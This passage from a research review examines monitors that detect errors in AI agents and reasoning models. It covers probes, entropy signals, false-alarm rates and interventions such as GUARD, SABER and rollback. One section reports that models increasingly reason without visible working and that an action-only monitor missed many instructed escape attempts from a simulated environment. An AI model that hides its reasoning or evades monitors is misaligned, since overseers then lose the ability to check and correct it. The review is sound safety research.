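| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

Some failures can be seen from the agent's behaviour alone. If an installation keeps failing, the record shows that the agent is stuck, whatever the task was. Other failures can be detected only by someone who knows what the task required. When an agent built the shared folder in its home directory, its final check showed nothing wrong, and only someone who knew the required location could tell that the work had failed. A monitor in ordinary use can usually see the agent's instructions, so the 28.8% figure is more relevant.

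The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that detection mostly confirms failures instead of anticipating them.

That conclusion follows partly from the test's design, because the monitor was asked whether lock-in had already happened. A monitor that answered perfectly would always have a lead time of zero. Lock-in also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Two agents could have identical records up to step 12 when only one is about to notice its mistake, and no monitor could tell them apart. Asking whether the agent has made an uncorrected error would be a fairer test of early warning. The low recall is bad news regardless, because the monitor missed most failures even after they had locked in.

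A monitor that uses less compute could scan an agent's commands for dangerous patterns, but Rahman and colleagues found that this would miss 77% of the 65 unsafe actions in their runs. For example, the command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of an experiment. In 54% of the cases, the annotators had labelled the unsafe step as correct, so a verifier trained on those labels would learn to let similar actions through.

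### Signals inside the model

A monitor can also use information from inside the model as it writes. The simplest such signal is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, 1 if it is torn between two equally likely tokens, and 3 if it is torn between eight.

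Zhu and colleagues found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model did mathematical reasoning, average entropy jumped at the step where an error began. It was also higher overall in invalid steps than in valid ones. Their program therefore checks the first token of each new step and intervenes if that token's entropy is above a chosen percentile of the entropies so far.

The jump is an average over a whole step, so it can't be calculated until the model has written that step, whereas the trigger uses only the step's first token. A percentile threshold also guarantees alarms in flawless solutions. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the program would react at about one step in ten even if the model were no more uncertain about first tokens than about any others, and it probably is more uncertain about them, because there are many ways to begin a sentence. Entropy also fails to detect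 confident mistakes. If a model is 99% sure that 12 × 15 is 170, entropy stays low.

Hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to its prediction, contain more information. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a hidden state and estimates the chance that something is wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that read only the first step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, or 98% of what a probe achieved with the full solution. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the first-step score was 0.686.

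The study takes this to mean that the model "knows" from the first step whether it will succeed. But the probe may have been recognising hard problems, as Bulut's results suggest, because a similar early signal there disappeared when answers to the same problem were compared. The two Qwen2.5 models in the study also behaved differently. In the smaller one, the probe separated right from wrong solutions best at step 1, which is consistent with it detecting difficulty. In the larger one, the gap between right and wrong solutions grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution, which looks more like a response to errors as they occur.

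Predicting that a solution will fail is a different task from finding the step that caused the failure. A probe trained on final answers gets no direct information about where a solution went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore also trains probes on how often new continuations from each point succeed, and on the step where the solution stops being recoverable. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) argues that token entropy is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning, and looks instead for unusual changes between consecutive hidden states. Its detector is trained on labelled steps but needs no labels or extra samples after training.

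The best evidence for catching errors as they happen comes from factual text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. They chose entities because a monitor can judge a name as soon as the model writes it, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. The probe scores every token with almost no extra computation. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, because the error may appear in only some of them, such as the last digits when a model wrongly writes that somebody was "born in 2002".

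On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and needs far more computation. The probes also detected wrong answers to math problems, although they were trained only on entities.

These scores measure agreement with imperfect labels. Claude 4 Sonnet made the labels by searching the web, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test on text with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities. An invented name is also a fairly self-contained error, unlike a bad plan, which may have no single token where it becomes wrong.

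### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it falsely flags 1% of correct steps, and its false alarms are independent, the share of clean 50-step runs with at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For other rates and lengths, the shares are:

| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
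| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such runs contain an error and the monitor catches 120 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 316 of the 800 clean runs, so nearly three quarters of the flagged runs contain no errors.

A probe can rank errors well and still be of little use for stopping long runs automatically. Keeping false alarms to 5% of clean 50-step runs requires a rate of about 0.1% per step, and a threshold that strict misses more errors, though AUROC alone doesn't determine how many. If the scores for true and false items followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch 70% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, 30% at 1% and only 10% at 0.1%.

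The independence assumption probably overstates the problem. The prefix monitor of Zhao, Li and colleagues wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of early prefixes from successful runs. If each check had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag more than half of all clean 30-step runs. But each prefix contains the previous one, so a monitor that wrongly flags a run at step 10 is likely to flag it again at step 11, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs. If they all fell in the same runs, only 2.5% of clean runs would be flagged.

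Waiting for a second alarm before acting also helps. If false alarms are independent and occur at 1% of steps, only 9% of error-free 50-step runs would have two or more. But waiting delays the response, and in the command-line study the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was a single step.

### When the reasoning isn't written down

Most of these monitors read what the model writes, which works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. If a model solves the pen problem without showing its working and writes only "$250", a monitor can flag the answer as wrong but has no step 2 to inspect. The first visible error is then the final answer, wherever the mistake occurred.

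In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They based this on tests of frontier models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

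OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text before any further training, the better it reasons without writing its steps down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects them to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

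A monitor can fall back on checking the agent's actions. In the AISI tests, an action-only monitor missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to break out of the most weakly protected simulated environment, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The agents had instructions to escape, so these figures don't measure how often such a monitor would miss an honest mistake. An agent doesn't try to hide an honest mistake, but the action may look just as ordinary.

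Probes don't depend on written reasoning, but they require access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could also detect invented entities in another model's text, which partly gets around this problem. An outsider could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's output, but only the part that the closed model writes down.

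## What is gained by intervening at risky steps?

Flagging a risky step helps only if the response improves the run. A response can repair a failing run, but it can also cause a run that would have succeeded to fail, and every check uses time and computing. Researchers have tried intervening at several points, from training before the run begins to choosing among finished runs.

### Training on a replaced step

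Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, use corrected errors as training data, so the trained model needs no extra checks when it runs. They collected very hard mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had mostly failed in every one of 64 or 128 attempts. The method then works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes one replacement step, typically under 200 tokens long.
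3. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the replacement if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
4. The model trains on the correct opening and the replacement, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

On 334 of these problems, the researchers compared the replacement with other places to restart:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
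|---|---|
| The beginning | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 31 |
| Just after the first error, left in place | 29 |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 47 |
| A replacement written with the reference solution | 80 |

Restarting from just before the error solved hardly more problems than leaving the error in. On problems this hard, removing a mistake does little unless a better step replaces it. Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution, which a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have.

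The paper reports a 22-fold rise in the average success rate, from 0.07% with the error to 1.56% with the replacement. The 0.07% figure doesn't fit the table. If 29 of 334 problems each had at least one success in 32 attempts, the average must be at least 0.27%, so the rise is at most sixfold.

The effect on the finished model was smaller. On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, an Olympiad-level test, the original model scored 11.7%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 23.5%, and training on replacement steps before reinforcement learning raised it to 25.6%. Across four tests, adding the replacement steps improved the average score by about 3 points over reinforcement learning alone. Training on the full reference solutions first left the model below its original average, even after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the solutions being so unlike the model's own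 writing.

In these failed attempts, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so a safeguard that covers only the opening steps would miss many of them.

### Three short continuations

GUARD, the program that Zhu and colleagues built on their findings about entropy, intervenes while the model is reasoning. When the first token of a new step has unusually high entropy, the program generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is what the model would have written anyway, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". The program keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

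A second mechanism starts when less than a fifth of the 10,000-token budget remains. The program stops branching, and if the model is about to write "Wait", the program ends the reasoning there so that the model has to answer.

The table shows accuracy without and with GUARD. The first two models are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and the third is QwQ-32B:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
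|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% → 33.3% | 33.3% → 60.0% | 53.3% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 36.7% → 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.0% → 72.5% | 82.5% → 87.5% | 77.5% → 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.9% → 81.2% | 87.5% → 90.6% | 92.4% → 93.0% |
| Minerva (university science) | 29.5% → 34.6% | 39.7% → 41.9% | 46.0% → 50.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1% → 43.7% | 52.6% → 55.9% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
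| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.8% → 20.7% | 43.5% → 50.0% | 73.8% → 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 33.8% → 47.0% | 44.4% → 56.6% | 56.1% → 54.5% |
| Average | 36.2% → 45.0% | 51.3% → 59.8% | 61.8% → 71.3% |
| Average tokens | 6,600 → 7,300 | 6,000 → 6,700 | 6,600 → 7,500 |

These are large gains for 11% to 14% more tokens. Writing four full solutions and taking a majority vote used more than three times as many tokens as a single solution and scored 2 to 8 points lower than GUARD on average. The biggest gains are on AIME, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 26.7 points means it solved eight more problems.

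Much of the gain seems to depend on ending the reasoning before the model runs out of tokens. Without the late cut-off, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0%, only 1.7 points above its score without GUARD. On AIME 2024 it solved 10 problems without GUARD, 11 with branching alone and 18 with both branching and the cut-off. A model that uses up its tokens before answering gets no credit, so the cut-off can raise the score without correcting any error. Branching contributes too, since removing any one of the three continuations lowered the average by 2.7 to 5.5 points. Zhu and colleagues did not test the cut-off alone, so their results don't show how much each part adds.

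Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy favors confident text, so in the pen problem the rule could pick a continuation that carries 170 forward over one that less confidently recalculates and finds 180. The rule may still pick well more often than not, since wrong steps had higher entropy on average. The researchers did not compare it with picking one of the three continuations at random, which would be the natural test. They also report results from the best settings they tried on these same eight tests, so the gain on new tests may be smaller. Raising the entropy threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile, for example, cut the average to 54.8%.

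### Checking before an action takes effect

An agent can discard bad reasoning but may be unable to reverse an action such as issuing a refund. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes mutating actions, which change something outside the agent, from actions that only gather information. The paper studies τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop.

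For each run, they compared the number of mutating actions with the number in a successful reference run, and did the same for other actions. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference was related to the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each extra or missing mutating action was associated with 55% to 96% lower odds of success, depending on the model and the type of task. For other actions, the odds were 1% to 19% lower.

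The largest effect was for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks. If a run had a 70% chance of success, one mismatch in its mutating actions would lower that to about 9%, while one in its other actions would lower it to about 65%.

Part of this result follows from how τ-Bench scores runs. Whether a run passes depends largely on whether the database ends in the right state, so an extra cancellation nearly always means failure, while an extra search leaves the database unchanged. The regression also counts actions without checking their content, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking shows no mismatch if the number of cancellations is right. The finding supports checking at mutating steps, because that is the last chance to stop an error from doing damage. It doesn't show that errors begin there, since a wrong refund may result from a rule the agent misread ten steps earlier.

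SABER adds three safeguards. Before a mutating action, a second model restates the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules. Finally, it replaces old parts of the conversation with summaries and retrieves only those that bear on the current request. Mutating actions make up 14% to 18% of steps, so the user answers about one extra question for every six steps.

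The researchers found mistakes in τ-Bench itself, including reference solutions that broke the airline's own rules. On their corrected version, success without and with SABER was:

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The weakest model gained most. The small changes for GPT-5 could be chance, since there are only 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, even though each figure averages three runs. In a separate test with Qwen3, reminders and confirmation each added about 10 points on airline tasks when used alone, and 20.7 when used together. On retail tasks, either one alone did slightly better than both.

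Asking the user to confirm a step brings in information the agent doesn't have. The simulated customer knows which flight it wants and can object to the wrong one, but a real customer who has already approved five requests may approve the sixth without reading it. On SWE-bench Verified, where no user was available, the researchers could use only the reminders, and Qwen3's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

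### Warnings and rollback

A monitor can also respond after an action, by warning the agent or by undoing the action and letting the agent try again. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from each step whether the run would fail, and allowed it up to three interventions per run. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

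Interventions often made the agents worse. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version of the method. GLM-4.7 scored 70.3% without intervention, and no version of the method raised its score. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, every version lowered every agent's score. The clearest gain was in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 5.8% to 8.6%.

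The researchers describe the trade-off with a formula. Let p be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time without intervention (p). Intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. Intervention helped only because there were so few successes to lose. With the same r and d, an agent that failed half its tasks would lose about 22 points.

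The values of r and d reflect chance as well as the effect of intervention, because two unassisted runs of the same task can end differently. If an agent had an independent 11% chance of success on every run, a second attempt with no intervention would "lose" 89% of its successes and "rescue" 11% of its failures. These chance changes cancel out on average in the formula, so the overall losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are still real.

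The critic's high AUROC may mostly reflect task difficulty, as it did for the failure predictors discussed earlier. Its test data came from only 21 tasks. Its training labels recorded only how each run ended, so a correct alarm does not necessarily mean that the latest action was wrong. Vasudev and colleagues also estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points with these simple responses.

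Rolling back an action can fail even when the alarm is right, because an agent that keeps the same plan is likely to do something similar again. This happened in Gumaan's experiments with deleted tool calls.

Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix 35 of 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have carried it forward again. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to shared records that restoring one agent wouldn't correct.

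Restoring the agent also doesn't reverse what it has done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat a payment. Ordinary software often prevents this by labelling each request so the payment service can detect a repeat. But an agent writes its request afresh, and if it words the request differently, the label may no longer match.

The same study asked which controls could have both detected the fault and reached the affected part of the system:

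| Control | Share of 95 failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Saved checkpoints alone | 1% |

Checkpoints score so low because a saved copy can't detect errors, so something else has to decide when to use it. Claude judged all of this by reading the runs, and nobody reran the agents with a control in place. The 74% is therefore the share of failures that a judge might have reached. The share it would have prevented could be much smaller, since the judges in TRAVERSE often misplaced the first mistake.

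### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues used Scout, their small verifier, after the agents had finished. Scout scored several runs of the same task and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, and on SWE-bench Verified to 78.0%, compared with 75.6%.

The size of the second gain depends on what Scout is compared with. The best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of the SWE-bench tasks in a single attempt. Scout beat that by 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. The Terminal-Bench gain is larger, at about seven or eight of 89 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same runs, reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench.

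Selection doesn't change anything during a run, so the agents make the same mistakes as before. Scout tries to pick a run in which those mistakes didn't matter. It can't make a good run fail, but it may choose a bad run instead, and it can't help if every attempt fails. The pools held five runs per task for Terminal-Bench and about three for SWE-bench, so most of the extra computation comes from running the agent several times.

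Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment. A code repository is easy to copy, but five agents working on the same customer's account could issue five refunds before anyone chose which attempt to keep.

### What does checking cost?

Some systems check at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a warning sign. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta uses with its coding agents. Every few steps, a second model reads the record so far, looking for ignored instructions, loops and repeated tool failures. The agent keeps working during the check, which avoids delay, but any advice may arrive several steps late.

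Among 5,194 conversations with one intervention, a judge model classified 91% of the agents as recovered, meaning that the problem did not recur in the next 15 steps and the agent made progress. Some of those agents would have recovered anyway, so a 15-day trial on half of the live traffic gives better evidence. It found statistically significant falls in tool failures, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in. By these measures the work went more smoothly, but the final code could still be wrong.

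An invented example shows how checking every step, only flagged steps or fixed points might compare. Take 1,000 runs of 50 steps, where 400 would fail because of a single error and 600 would succeed. Suppose that:

- a check costs a fifth as much as an agent step;
- a check catches 60% of the errors it covers, and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm;
- an immediate repair saves the run half the time;
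- a false alarm ruins a good run 20% of the time.

For flagged steps, a cheap trigger selects 10 steps per run, and these include 70% of the errors. For fixed points, each check covers the previous 10 steps, but the delay halves the repair rate to 25%. Leaving out the cost of the trigger and the repairs, the results are:

| | Every step | Flagged steps | Every tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 20% | 4% | 2% |
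| Errors caught | 240 | 168 | 240 |
| Failing runs saved | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Good runs interrupted | 237 | 57 | 29 |
| Good runs ruined | 47 | 11 | 6 |
| Net gain in successful runs | 73 | 73 | 54 |

Checking every step saves the most failing runs, but it ruins so many good ones that its net gain is no larger than that of checking a fifth of the steps. If a false alarm ruined a good run half the time, the net gains would be about 2, 55 and 45. If false alarms did no harm, checking every step would clearly save the most runs.

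Task difficulty also matters. If only 100 runs would otherwise fail and the other assumptions stayed the same, checking every step would lose 41 successful runs overall, while the other two methods would gain 4 and 6. Vasudev and colleagues likewise found that intervention did the most harm where agents were already doing well.

They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without intervention, before using a system like this. A pilot of that size would probably detect a 26-point loss, but it couldn't reliably detect the 7-point gain in this example, because the difference between two sets of 50 runs has a standard error of about 10 points.
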